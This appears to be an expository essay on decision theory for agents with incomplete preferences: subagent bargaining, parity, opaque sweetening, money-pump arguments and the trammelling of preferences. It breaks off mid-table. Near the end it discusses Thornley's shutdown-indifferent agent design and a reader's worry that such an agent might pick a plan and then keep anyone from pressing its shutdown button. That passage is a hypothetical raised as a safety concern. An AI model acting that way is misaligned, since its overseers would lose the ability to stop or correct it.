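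A weighted sum requires honest reports from subagents, which can gain by exaggerating. In 2025 Ngo therefore proposed incentive-compatible procedures, in which each party does best by following the rules, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. Subagents might settle predictions in a betting market, bid for control over actions and vote on values. Ngo hypothesises that expected utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions together would often arrive at something similar, but nobody has proved this.

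*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025), an early formal treatment, represents each subagent by a probability distribution over outcomes, which serves as both its beliefs and its goals. A subagent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. The paper combines subagents by multiplying their probabilities for each outcome, each raised to the power of the subagent's weight, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A subagent gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the combined distribution than under its own.

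Subagents with different probabilities can sometimes all gain by multiplying them together, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. Suppose two subagents each assign 60% to a shared favourite, just under 40% to a second choice of their own, and 0.01% to the other's second choice. Multiplying almost eliminates both second choices and raises the shared favourite to about 98%. Each subagent's expected utility rises from about −0.67 to −0.60. If the subagents average their probabilities instead, they can never all gain.

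Lee and colleagues also prove two results that limit the idea. For some sets of subagents, no choice of weights lets every subagent gain. And if a subagent that gains is itself made up of smaller parts, some of those parts can lose. The second result is awkward for a theory that is supposed to work the same way at every level, because a bargain that suits the members of a coalition may not suit the parts that make up each member.

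The programme also lacks a replacement for independence. *Coalitional agency* lists this as an open problem, along with how coalitions relate to known bargaining solutions and how they can function if every part has a say in every decision. It describes the approach as speculative and vague. Some of Ngo's readers doubted that the approach is needed. One observed that a single agent could consult its parts and act as their coalition would wish without being built as a coalition. In the discussion of Garrabrant's work, a commenter argued that rules such as the Nash product are institutions for parties with different interests, and that calling their results a group's "preferences" is likely to cause confusion.

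The case for coalitional agency is therefore strongest where the parts can deceive each other or break their promises, as the parts of companies and countries clearly can. Whether the goals of a single mind behave this way is an empirical question, and so far the programme has assumed an answer.

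## Choosing when goals cannot be traded off exactly

Weighted sums and bargaining rely on exact numbers, such as the weight of each goal or the disagreement point. Agents with incomplete preferences, like the people who could not decide how to weigh a forest against a village, have no such numbers. The other three axioms may still determine many of their choices.

### The small-improvement argument

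An agent that prefers neither of two options may find them equally good, in which case completeness holds. We can test for this by improving one option slightly.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe a person who has time to rescue only one parent, the mother from a flood or the father from an avalanche, and has no preference between them. The person then remembers that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not of avalanche victims, so saving the father now comes with a small benefit. If the two rescues had been equally good, this benefit would make saving the father better. But the person may still have no preference, in which case the rescues were not equally good.

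The argument has the same form for any options A and B, where A+ is a slightly better version of A:

1. The agent prefers neither A nor B.
2. The agent prefers A+ to A.
3. The agent does not prefer A+ to B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, which contradicts the third step. So A and B are neither ranked nor equally good.

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) calls this attitude insensitive to mild sweetening. It also occurs in trivial choices. Someone torn between bowling and a picnic may stay torn after learning that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents.

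So no utility function fits these preferences. If the agent prefers neither A nor B, their utilities must be equal. A+ must then have a higher utility than B, but the agent doesn't prefer A+ to B.

Further thought may settle some of these cases, but probably not all of them. The economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms of utility theory, even as a standard for rational agents (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). Bales and colleagues add that an agent's actions have infinitely many possible outcomes, and that no finite mind can form and keep consistent preferences over all of them.

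### Parity and vagueness

The philosopher Ruth Chang draws a stronger conclusion from such cases. *Decision Making in the Face of Parity* (Schoenfield, 2014) discusses an example in which a cup of tea tastes neither better nor worse than a cup of coffee, and adding a little sugar improves the tea but does not make it better than the coffee. If the two drinks were equally good, the sugar would make the tea better than the coffee, just as adding a penny to four quarters makes them worth more than a dollar bill. Chang concludes that the drinks are "on a par", a fourth way for two things to compare besides better, worse and equally good. Unlike equality, parity isn't transitive. Tea with sugar is on a par with coffee, and coffee is on a par with plain tea, but tea with sugar is better than plain tea.

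Other philosophers, including John Broome, think the ranking is only vague. No exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, and there may be no exact amount of sugar at which the tea becomes better than the coffee. On this view the tea is definitely either better, worse or equally good, but it is indeterminate which. Chang denies that the cases are vague and holds that none of the three relations applies.

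The small-improvement argument does not distinguish between these readings, because on both of them a little sugar will not settle the choice. Bales and colleagues also treat parity and plain incomparability alike, because an agent that finds two options on a par lacks a preference, as does one that cannot compare them.

### Agreement among utility functions

Aumann showed in 1962 that, under suitable conditions, an agent with incomplete preferences still has a utility function that agrees with every preference it does have, but the function also ranks options that the agent leaves unranked. Later economists, notably Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok in 2004, avoided this by using a set of utility functions. One lottery is better than another if it has higher expected utility according to every function in the set. Two lotteries are equally good if every function gives them the same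 expected utility, and unranked if the functions disagree.

Any preferences that satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity can be represented by a set of utility functions. Conversely, preferences defined by such a set always satisfy independence, because mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion shrinks the difference between their expected utilities under every function but never reverses it.

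Suppose an agent with two goals, A and B, takes a weighted sum of their values but has no exact weights. The weight on A, w, can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and the weight on B is 1 − w. Each value of w gives one utility function in the set. The table shows the expected utilities of the four plans for three values of w.

| Plan | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1: A only | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
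| Plan 2: B only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Plan 3: both or neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plan 4: A only or B only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Plans 3 and 4 are equally good because every function gives both 0.5. All the other pairs are unranked. If the agent were also unsure whether its goals complement or replace each other, the set would contain some functions with positive interactions and some with negative ones, and Plans 3 and 4 would be unranked too.

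A bonus worth 0.1 under every function raises Plan 1's range from 0.2–0.8 to 0.3–0.9. The improved plan is better than Plan 1, although their ranges overlap, because every function gives it 0.1 more. It is still unranked against Plan 2. Plan 1 would need a bonus of more than 0.6 to be better than Plan 2 even for w = 0.2.

The set determines which options are better, but the agent also needs a rule for choosing among unranked options. The simplest rule permits any option unless the agent prefers an alternative to it, so it permits all four plans. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, under which a permissible option must be best according to at least one function in the set. The two rules differ over compromises. Suppose a fifth plan is certain to fulfil both goals to degree 0.4, which is worth 0.4 under every function. If the options are this compromise, Plan 1 and Plan 2,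 the simplest rule permits all three. Levi's rule excludes the compromise, because for every w either Plan 1 or Plan 2 is worth at least 0.5. But if only one of those two plans is available alongside the compromise, Levi's rule permits the compromise.

### Two boxes and a dollar

Suppose you have no preference between a skiing holiday in the Alps and a beach holiday, and adding a dollar to either would not make you prefer it. Someone has tossed a fair coin to decide which holiday's voucher to put in a larger box and which to put in a regular one. Both boxes are closed, and the larger one also contains a dollar. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (Doody 2019) gives this version of a case that Hare introduced as opaque sweetening.

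| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Take the larger box | Alps + $1 | Beach + $1 |
| Take the regular box | Beach | Alps |

Both boxes offer an even chance of each holiday, and the larger one also contains a dollar. Yet however the coin landed, you do not prefer the larger box's contents to the regular box's.

Hare describes two theories for such cases. Prospectism considers every way of completing the agent's preferences, represents each by a utility function, and compares options by expected utility. For any such function u, the values are

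- larger box: 0.5 × u(Alps + $1) + 0.5 × u(Beach + $1)
- regular box: 0.5 × u(Beach) + 0.5 × u(Alps).

Every function assigns a higher value to a holiday with a dollar than to the same holiday without one, so the larger box has the higher value under every function. Prospectism therefore requires you to take the larger box.

Hare argues for this by appealing to reasons. The dollar is a reason to take the larger box, and there is no reason to take the regular box instead, because anything you could mention in its favour, such as the chance of skiing, is equally true of the larger box.

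Deferentialism permits you to take either box. The argument for it is that you may defer to what you would prefer if you knew more. If you knew whether the coin had landed heads or tails, you would have no preference between the boxes in either case. You already know this, so it seems odd that not knowing how the coin landed should oblige you to take the larger box. Formally, deferentialism lets you use a different utility function in each state of the world. For example, you can value the beach more highly if the coin landed heads and the Alps more highly if it landed tails, which gives the regular box the higher expected utility.

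Hare cautiously prefers prospectism. A review of Hare's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews shows how much can depend on this choice. A rescuer can row left and save one stranded person in three hours, or row right and save another in two and a half, without knowing who is where. Each person is equally likely to be on either side, so rowing right gives both better prospects. Prospectism therefore requires rowing right, even if the rescuer would have no preference after learning who was where. Hare uses such reasoning to reach broadly utilitarian conclusions about rescue and even about killing one person to save several. The reviewer objects that this reasoning treats a conflict between two people's interests as if there were no conflict, just because the rescuer doesn't know who is where.

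Deferentialism also has a serious drawback. Lederman points out in *Of marbles and matchsticks* that it can permit an agent to refuse a very favourable bet even when only one goal is at stake. Suppose a coin toss would raise the fulfilment of goal A by 0.3 on heads and lower it by 0.1 on tails, with no effect on B. The bet is worth accepting under any fixed weight on A. But an agent that gives A a weight of 0.2 on heads and 0.8 on tails values the bet at 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.01, so deferentialism lets it refuse. Lederman's own example is a coin toss that wins a hundred matchsticks or loses one.

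### Options that are never worse

Bales and colleagues reject prospectism without adopting deferentialism. They defend Competitiveness, the principle that an option is permissible if, in every state of the world, its outcome is no worse than the outcome of any alternative. The regular box meets this condition, so they hold that taking it is permissible. They apply the principle only where the agent's choice does not affect the probabilities of the states. Without this restriction, someone could reason that taking shelter in an air raid is pointless because they will either die or survive.

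Their argument relies on the similarity to ordinary dominance reasoning, which permits an option that is at least as good as its rivals in every state. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* replies that the similarity is superficial. Two options that are each at least as good as the other in every state have equally good outcomes, but two options that are each only *no worse* than the other in every state can still differ in ways that matter, as the boxes do.

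Bales and colleagues also suggest a stronger principle, under which an option is required if it is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better. This version leads to circular preferences, as Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, show with three gambles and three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
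| First | Alps + $1 | Beach | Alps |
| Second | Alps | Alps + $1 | Beach |
| Third | Beach | Alps | Alps + $1 |

The first gamble is better than the second in state 1 and unranked against it in the other states, so the principle ranks the first above the second. By the same reasoning, it ranks the second above the third because of state 2, and the third above the first because of state 3.

Schoenfield gives a different argument for permitting either box. She argues that expected value matters only as a means of getting things of value, so a theory shouldn't require agents to choose an option that they know will bring no more value than the alternative. She calls this constraint LINK. Similarly, a doctor who recommended spinach over kale, knowing that neither was healthier, would be basing the recommendation on something other than health. In one of her examples, a donor thinks a meals programme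 and a school arts programme are on a par, and knows that one lies to the east and the other to the west, but has forgotten which. Driving east would also let the donor give a traveller a lift. Every utility function in the donor's set favours driving east, but LINK permits driving west, because the donor knows that driving east will bring no more value, even with the lift.

Schoenfield grants that many people feel the donor should help the traveller, but suggests that driving west might show bad character without being irrational. Schoenfield also doubts that treating parity as vagueness would help, because it would then be definitely true that the donor ought to drive east, even though the donor knows that neither outcome is definitely better.

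The philosopher Ralf Bader defends choosing the larger box by using stochastic dominance rather than expected value. Here, one option stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome a higher chance. Both boxes give a 50% chance of something at least as good as the plain Alpine holiday, and likewise for the beach. But only the larger box gives any chance, again 50%, of something at least as good as the Alps with a dollar. If an agent cares only about outcomes and their probabilities, it has no reason to care which outcome goes with heads and which with tails.

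Francis and Gustafsson agree with Bader and try to explain where the opposing arguments go wrong. They call the principle behind those arguments Statewise Maximality. Under this principle, the agent considers only whether it prefers one outcome to another overall, and ignores how the outcomes compare on each goal. Suppose the prizes are careers as a lawyer and as a poet, and one gamble adds a dollar to the salary in either career. Being a lawyer pays better, and being a poet is more fulfilling. Over the two results of the coin toss, the gambles offer the same fulfilment, but the sweetened gamble offers more money. Since money and fulfilment are the two things the agent cares about, its goals taken together favour the sweetened gamble.

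They also argue directly that the agent should not mind which prize goes with which side of the coin. Take three equally likely states and three prizes, an apple, an orange and poison. Everyone can rank the fruit above the poison, so a swap between a fruit and the poison in two equally likely states should make no difference. Starting from apple, orange, poison (in states 1, 2 and 3), three such swaps exchange the fruits:

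1. Swapping the apple and the poison gives poison, orange, apple.
2. Swapping the poison and the orange gives orange, poison, apple.
3. Swapping the poison and the apple gives orange, apple, poison.

The agent should therefore be indifferent between the first arrangement and the last. By the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, the agent can ignore state 3, because both arrangements have poison there. They then differ only in that the apple and the orange are swapped. The same steps show that you should be indifferent between the regular box and the larger box without its dollar, so the larger box with the dollar is better.

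This is a strong argument because it doesn't require comparing unlike goods. It assumes transitivity and the sure-thing principle. A defender of Competitiveness can reject the sure-thing principle, but must then explain why an agent that cares only about outcomes should care which outcome occurs in which state.

### When the better prospect is probably worse

In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody shows that the agent who takes the larger box has to accept a less comfortable conclusion. Suppose the box now contains 20 dollars, still too little to settle a preference between the holidays. You can pay 2.50 dollars to get the larger box for certain, or you can roll a die for free and get the regular box if it lands on 1 and the larger box otherwise.

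If you roll a 1, you get one holiday instead of the other with 17.50 dollars, and you have no preference between those. If you roll any other number, you get the same holiday with 2.50 dollars more than if you had paid. Rolling therefore has a five in six chance of being better than paying and no chance of being worse, so it seems rationally permissible. Yet three comparisons lead to the conclusion that you must pay.

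| Option | Heads, die 1 | Heads, die 2–6 | Tails, die 1 | Tails, die 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Alps + $17.50 | Alps + $17.50 | Beach + $17.50 | Beach + $17.50 |
| Regular box and $17 | Beach + $17 | Beach + $17 | Alps + $17 | Alps + $17 |
| Regular box and a ticket | Beach | Beach + $20.25 | Alps | Alps + $20.25 |
| Roll | Beach | Alps + $20 | Alps | Beach + $20 |

1. Paying is better than the regular box with 17 dollars. The chances of each holiday are the same, and paying gives 50 cents more.
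2. The regular box with 17 dollars is better than the regular box with a ticket that pays 20.25 dollars unless the die lands on 1. The holidays are identical in every state, and the ticket is worth only 5/6 × 20.25, or about 16.88 dollars, to somebody who is neutral about risk.
3. The regular box with the ticket is better than rolling. The chances of each holiday with or without money are the same, but the ticket pays 25 cents more.

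By transitivity, paying is better than rolling.

The first and third comparisons rely on swapping the holidays between heads and tails. Doody breaks each swap into steps in which the agent can rank the outcomes in every state, because defenders of Competitiveness would object to simply assuming that swaps make no difference. Consider a gamble that gives both holidays on heads and neither on tails, as Plan 3 does with two goals. Compared with the beach on heads and the Alps on tails, it adds the Alps on heads and removes it on tails, and these changes balance. Compared with the Alps on heads and the beach on tails, it does the same with the beach. So all three gambles are equally good. This assumes that the value of one holiday doesn't depend on having the other, the same condition that makes Plans 3 and 4 equally good.

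Doody sees two promising responses. The agent can accept that it must sometimes choose an option that is probably worse and never better, or it can give up transitivity. A compromise that takes the larger box in Hare's case but permits rolling the die here also has problems. Under that view, adding a dollar to the regular box may leave it worse than a larger box with a bigger bonus, while adding a lottery ticket worth less than a dollar may make the regular box permissible again, because the ticket might win.

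A comparison with cases of complete preferences can make prospectism's verdict easier to accept. In those cases, a rational agent often takes an option that will probably turn out slightly worse, such as buying insurance. But insurance might turn out better, whereas paying for the box never will. This remains strange, but giving up transitivity seems worse.

### Marbles and matchsticks

Lederman presents a conflict that arises even for agents who take the larger box. Mira always wants more marbles and more matchsticks. She would give up a matchstick for a hundred marbles, but she has no preference about giving up two marbles for four matchsticks, or two matchsticks for four marbles. She would still have no preference if she got five instead of four. Her preferences fit the earlier set of utility functions, with the weight on matchsticks ranging from 0.2 to 0.8. For the small numbers here,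 she values each additional marble or matchstick as much as the last, and she neither likes nor dislikes risk.

She can now play what Lederman calls the Hard Game. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. On average she gains one of each, which she would certainly like, but she prefers neither outcome to what she already has.

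The principle of Negative Dominance implies that she should not prefer the game. It requires that an agent who prefers one lottery to another also prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. For complete preferences this is almost trivial, because it only rules out preferring a lottery whose best outcome is no better than the other's worst. The principle is also weaker than Competitiveness. It does not rule out taking the larger box, because the Alps with a dollar is better than the Alps without one, even though the two occur on different sides of the coin.

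The opposite conclusion follows from independence if we also assume that Mira values a gamble at its average outcome when only matchsticks or only marbles are at stake. Each pair in the table gives the change in matchsticks and then in marbles, and each roll of the four-sided die is equally likely.

| Die | Original game | Improved game | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, −2) |
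| 2 | (−4, 0) | (−4, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| 4 | (0, −4) | (4, −4) | (4, −2) |

1. An even gamble between gaining and losing four matchsticks is exactly as good as doing nothing, and so is the same gamble with marbles. The original game is a coin toss between these two gambles. By independence it is also exactly as good as doing nothing.
2. The improved game adds four marbles when the die lands on 2 and four matchsticks when it lands on 4. Mira prefers it to the original game, and therefore to doing nothing.
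3. Rolls 2 and 3 of the improved game both give four marbles and differ only in matchsticks. An even gamble between them is as good as their average, (−2, 4). Rolls 1 and 4 both give four matchsticks, and their average is (4, −2).
4. By independence, Mira can replace each pair of rolls with its average without changing the value of the game. The result is an even chance of (4, −2) and (−2, 4), which is the Hard Game.

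So she must prefer the Hard Game to doing nothing, which contradicts Negative Dominance.

The same conflict appears among the plans for goals A and B. The compromise plan fulfils both goals to degree 0.4 and is worth 0.4 under every function, while Plan 4 is worth 0.5. So Plan 4 is better, although neither of its possible outcomes (A alone or B alone) is better than the compromise.

### What each way out costs

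The agent can keep independence and give up Negative Dominance. This lets it use a set of utility functions, but its preferences then look strange. Mira has no preference between keeping what she has and making either of the two trades. But if she is instead offered a coin toss between the trades, she must take it, even though she doesn't value coin tosses in themselves. Lederman says that she would have to value some "global feature" of the game beyond the appeal of its prizes, and he wants an explanation of why rationality should demand this.

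One explanation is that incomplete preferences are vague. If w is the weight on matchsticks, the trade on heads is worth 4w − 2(1 − w) = 6w − 2, which is positive when w is above 1/3. The trade on tails is worth 4 − 6w, which is positive when w is below 2/3. So for every weight, at least one of the trades is better than doing nothing, though it is indeterminate which. The game as a whole is worth 1 for every weight, so it is definitely better than doing nothing. Lederman finds this explanation promising but limited, because people who believe that the trades are on a par, rather than vaguely ranked, cannot use it.

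Francis and Gustafsson offer an explanation that doesn't depend on vagueness. Suppose a new employee can choose either a salary of 160,000 dollars with 35 days of holiday, or a coin toss between 100,000 dollars with 55 days and 200,000 dollars with 5 days. The toss averages 150,000 dollars and 30 days, so the certain package offers more of both than the toss does on average. Someone who values money and holiday linearly could reasonably choose the certain package without preferring it to either package in the toss. On their view, an agent should care about money and holiday themselves, and Negative Dominance wrongly makes the agent care about whether it has an overall ranking of the packages.

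This reply works well for an agent whose goals are its reasons for choosing. It is weaker against somebody who doubts that averages matter in a single choice, since the employee will get only one package. But if Mira had enough marbles and matchsticks to play the Hard Game a hundred times, she would have about a 99.9% chance of ending up with more of both. She can prefer the whole series without violating Negative Dominance, because many of its outcomes are clearly better than what she has. An agent that accepts the principle may want to play a hundred times but have no preference for playing once.

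The second possibility is to give up independence. Lederman shows that an agent can satisfy both Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance while still valuing a gamble at its average whenever it can rank all the prizes. Such an agent would happily toss a coin to gain four of each or lose two of each, but would have no preference about the Hard Game, whose prizes it cannot rank. Step 4 then fails. The agent finds a certain (−2, 4) exactly as good as an even gamble between (−4, 4) and (0, 4), and likewise for the other pair, yet replacing the certain outcomes in a coin toss with these equally good gambles changes the toss's value. The usual reasons for rejecting independence don't explain this. Defenders of Allais's preferences generally hold that people may be averse to risk, but Mira's preferences would have to violate independence even though she is not averse to risk.

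Changing the assumptions about Mira does little to remove the conflict. Lederman proves that it remains under weaker assumptions than linear values and risk neutrality. Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti have a theory that avoids the conflict by restricting which outcomes can be unranked. But if Mira can be undecided about giving up marbles for matchsticks, it would be odd if she could not also be undecided about the reverse.

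The last possibility is to require complete preferences, which removes the conflict entirely. Lederman considers the puzzle weak evidence for this requirement. Suppose neither trade is better for Mira, they are not equally good, and she knows this. If told that rationality requires a preference, she could answer that there is nothing to base one on. Completeness would make lotteries easier to compare, but that gives her no reason to prefer marbles. A different argument for completeness is that an agent without it might accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off.

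## Whether agents with incomplete preferences can be exploited

A money pump is a series of trades that makes an agent pay for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that rational preferences must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The argument works well against circular preferences, but it needs the further assumption that an agent should ignore options it has already turned down to work against incomplete preferences.

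### A pump for circular preferences

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a job candidate in 1955 who has been offered a full professorship at 5,000 dollars. The dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at 5,500 dollars and an assistant professorship at 6,000. The candidate wants both prestige and pay, and will give up a little pay, but not a lot, for more prestige. So the candidate prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. An agent that ignores small differences on its main goal can easily have cyclic preferences like these, as the section on ranked goals showed.

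A dean charges a candidate 20 dollars for each change of position. The candidate pays to move from full to assistant professor, then to associate, and then back to full, losing 60 dollars in total. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, calls this a dominated strategy, because another available strategy does strictly better. He claims that anyone who avoids dominated strategies must act as if they had consistent utilities.

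A candidate who knows the dean's plans can avoid the loss by thinking ahead. Suppose only the last swap costs money. The candidate foresees that, after becoming an associate professor, they would pay 20 dollars to be a full professor again. Moving from assistant to associate would therefore leave them a full professor but 20 dollars poorer, and they prefer the assistant professorship to that. So they accept the first swap and refuse the second.

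But the dean can use a different scheme. The dean now makes up to three offers, and the meeting ends as soon as the candidate accepts one:

1. Pay 20 dollars and keep the full professorship.
2. Swap it for the associate professorship.
3. Swap it for the assistant professorship.

A candidate who refuses all three offers keeps the full professorship for free. But the candidate would accept the third offer, because they prefer an assistant professorship to a full one. The second offer is therefore a choice between an associate and an assistant professorship, so the candidate would accept that too. That makes the first offer a choice between a full professorship less 20 dollars and an associate professorship, so the candidate pays. Gustafsson shows that with a longer series of offers, the candidate could pay over a million dollars.

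Reasoning this way, from the last choice to the first, is called backward induction. It usually assumes that people would still choose rationally after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) consider this assumption implausible in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. The dean's second scheme doesn't need it, because each choice that backward induction recommends ends the meeting.

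Some philosophers still doubt that the argument applies to everybody. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, points out that people with circular preferences could also avoid the loss by temporarily changing their preferences, or by acting against them at the crucial moment. Thoma concludes that only agents who want their dispositions to choose to stay stable across time and situations have to avoid circular preferences.

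### A loss that may happen

The case against incomplete preferences starts from a weaker money pump. Take the agent from the previous section, whose weight on goal A can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. It has no preference between Plan 1 (A only) and Plan 2 (B only), and adding a bonus worth 0.1 to Plan 1 does not change this. Suppose it has Plan 1 with the bonus, and somebody offers to swap this for Plan 2, and then to swap Plan 2 for Plan 1 without the bonus. The agent has no preference against either swap, but if it accepts both, it loses the bonus for nothing.

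However, its preferences don't require it to make either swap. It can keep what it has, or stop at Plan 2, which is no worse than what it started with. Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step, and non-forcing if rationality permits this but doesn't require it. The dean's second scheme is forcing, so the candidate will lose money, whereas the two-plan scheme is non-forcing, so the agent may lose the bonus. If it tossed a coin over each swap, that would happen a quarter of the time.

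A non-forcing pump is also an unreliable way to exploit an agent, because the agent may stop after the first swap. The exploiter has then only exchanged Plan 2 for Plan 1 with the bonus.

### A loss that must happen

Gustafsson builds a forcing pump by asking which swap is the mistake when an agent makes both. The second seems blameless, because the bonus is already gone and the agent has no preference between the remaining plans, so the mistake must be the first. Gustafsson concludes that an agent should take precautions by not giving up an option when doing so might lead to something worse and can't lead to anything better.

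This rule protects the agent from the first scheme but exposes it to another. Suppose the agent has Plan 1 and receives up to four offers. The offers stop once it accepts one. Each payment lowers its utility by the stated amount, whatever its weights.

1. Keep Plan 1 and pay 0.1.
2. Keep Plan 1 and pay 0.2.
3. Swap Plan 1 for Plan 2.
4. Swap Plan 1 for Plan 2 and pay 0.1.

The agent can keep Plan 1 for free by refusing all four. But it reasons backwards as follows:

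- At the fourth offer it has no preference, so it might accept.
- Refusing the third offer might therefore leave it with Plan 2 less 0.1. This is worse than Plan 2, and refusing can't lead to anything better than Plan 2. As a precaution, it would accept the third offer.
- The second offer is then a choice between Plan 1 less 0.2 and Plan 2. It has no preference, so it might accept.
- Refusing the first offer might therefore leave it with Plan 1 less 0.2, and can't lead to anything better than Plan 1 less 0.1. As a precaution, it accepts the first offer and pays.

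Gustafsson also gives pumps against violations of transitivity and independence, but only something close to a pump for continuity.

The argument relies on a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, under which the rational choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach. An agent that accepts this principle has to ignore which options it turned down earlier.

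### Refusing what is worse than a refused option

In *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, Thornley (2023) proposes that agents never choose an option that is worse than one they have already turned down.

This policy defeats both schemes. In the first, an agent that has given up Plan 1 with the bonus will not accept Plan 1 without it. In the second, an agent that has refused to pay 0.1 for Plan 1 will not pay 0.2 for it, and an agent that has refused Plan 2 will not pay 0.1 to get it. An agent that refuses the first offer will therefore end up with Plan 1 or Plan 2 without paying. Neither outcome is worse than paying 0.1 for Plan 1, so the agent doesn't need to pay as a precaution.

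Thornley also argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences. Suppose the agent turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z. If it foresaw this choice, it would have turned down X only if at least one of Y and Z was not worse than X. Suppose Y is worse than X, so the policy requires the agent to choose Z. This would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would not have turned down X. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming and that it can predict its own choices. Thornley says that if an agent loses out because it lacks this knowledge or ability, the loss need not show a defect in its preferences.

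With circular preferences, the policy can require people to act against their preferences. After refusing the associate professorship, the job candidate may not choose the assistant professorship, which the candidate considers worse, and so would have to remain a full professor despite preferring to be an assistant professor.

Gustafsson objects to the policy because an option the agent can no longer have is a sunk cost and should not affect what it does next. This objection would be serious if the agent had to give up something it preferred. But an agent without a preference between two options needs some way of choosing, and it loses nothing by basing the choice on its past. Gustafsson is also asking what rationality requires, while Thornley is asking whether advanced artificial agents will end up maximising expected utility. Even if the policy were irrational in Gustafsson's sense, an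 agent could still follow it.

Thornley's title refers to theorems that writers on AI safety had cited as proof that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will pursue dominated strategies. Dominated strategies don't appear in the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, or Bolker and Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments, in which a set of bets guarantees a loss, constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid those too.

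### What happens to the gaps over time

An agent that follows Thornley's policy may begin to look as if it has complete preferences. Suppose it gives up Plan 1 with the bonus for Plan 2, thinking that this is its last choice, and is then unexpectedly offered Plan 1 without the bonus. It has no preference between Plan 1 and Plan 2, but the policy forbids it to switch back, so to an observer it seems to prefer Plan 2. After many such choices, it might behave exactly like an agent with complete preferences.

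Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls this worry trammelling and examines how extensive it can be. Petersen first strengthens Thornley's result. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it to. Petersen's rule lets the agent choose any plan that is acceptable now, except one that was worse than another such plan at an earlier point. Petersen proves that agents who plan ahead using this rule are opportunistic, including in a wide range of cases with uncertainty. The proofs don't require full transitivity, only that no cycle of "at least as good" contains a strict preference.

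How much trammelling occurs depends on what the agent foresees:

- If it knows all the choices it may face, Petersen argues that none occurs. A mule that can't compare hay with water may pick either. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it hasn't acquired a preference for hay.
- If further choices come as a surprise but contain no new options, the agent can still choose freely among all the options that were acceptable at the start.
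- If new options appear, as in the example with the bonus, some trammelling can occur, but Petersen proves a limit. Suppose all options fall into separate classes, with every pair ranked within a class and no pair ranked across classes. There will then always be at least one option from each class among which the agent can choose freely.

The last result would apply to a mule that couldn't compare any amount of hay with any amount of water. It doesn't apply to the agent with weights from 0.2 to 0.8, because a large enough bonus makes Plan 1 better than Plan 2, so its options don't fall into separate classes. That agent has a weaker guarantee, which is that it can choose freely among unranked options as long as no option it has encountered is better than any of them.

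The dispute matters in practice because Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to design AI agents that don't resist being shut down. Thornley proposes training an agent to have preferences only between courses of events in which it runs for the same length of time, so that it won't give anything up to hasten or delay its shutdown. The design would fail if such agents tended to complete their preferences.

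One of Petersen's readers objected that the argument about the mule merely moves the trammelling to the start. An agent might arbitrarily pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, then act to keep anyone from pressing it. Petersen replied that what matters is which plans were permissible at the start, since this shows where the agent lacks a preference. This is a good reason to say that the preferences are still incomplete, but it doesn't resolve the reader's worry about what the agent does once it has a plan.

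### Committees with vetoes

John Wentworth has defended both sides of this dispute. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth 2019) describes an agent that prefers pepperoni or mushrooms on its pizza to plain cheese, and likes both together best. If it is offered a swap between pepperoni and mushrooms, it keeps whichever it has. We can think of it as a committee of two, one member wanting pepperoni and the other mushrooms, in which each can veto any change. The committee never makes a series of trades that leaves it worse off than when it started, because every trade it accepts benefits at least one member and harms neither.

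Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. This is close to representing an agent by a set of utility functions, with the added rule that the agent keeps what it has unless a change is acceptable according to every function. Wentworth also suggests that many systems, including people and financial markets, are better modelled as committees than as agents with one utility function.

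Four years later, after an argument from Nate Soares, Wentworth withdrew the claim that nothing is wrong with such a committee. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that its members can gain by agreeing to complete their preferences. Their example has two members, David and John, with these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
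| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

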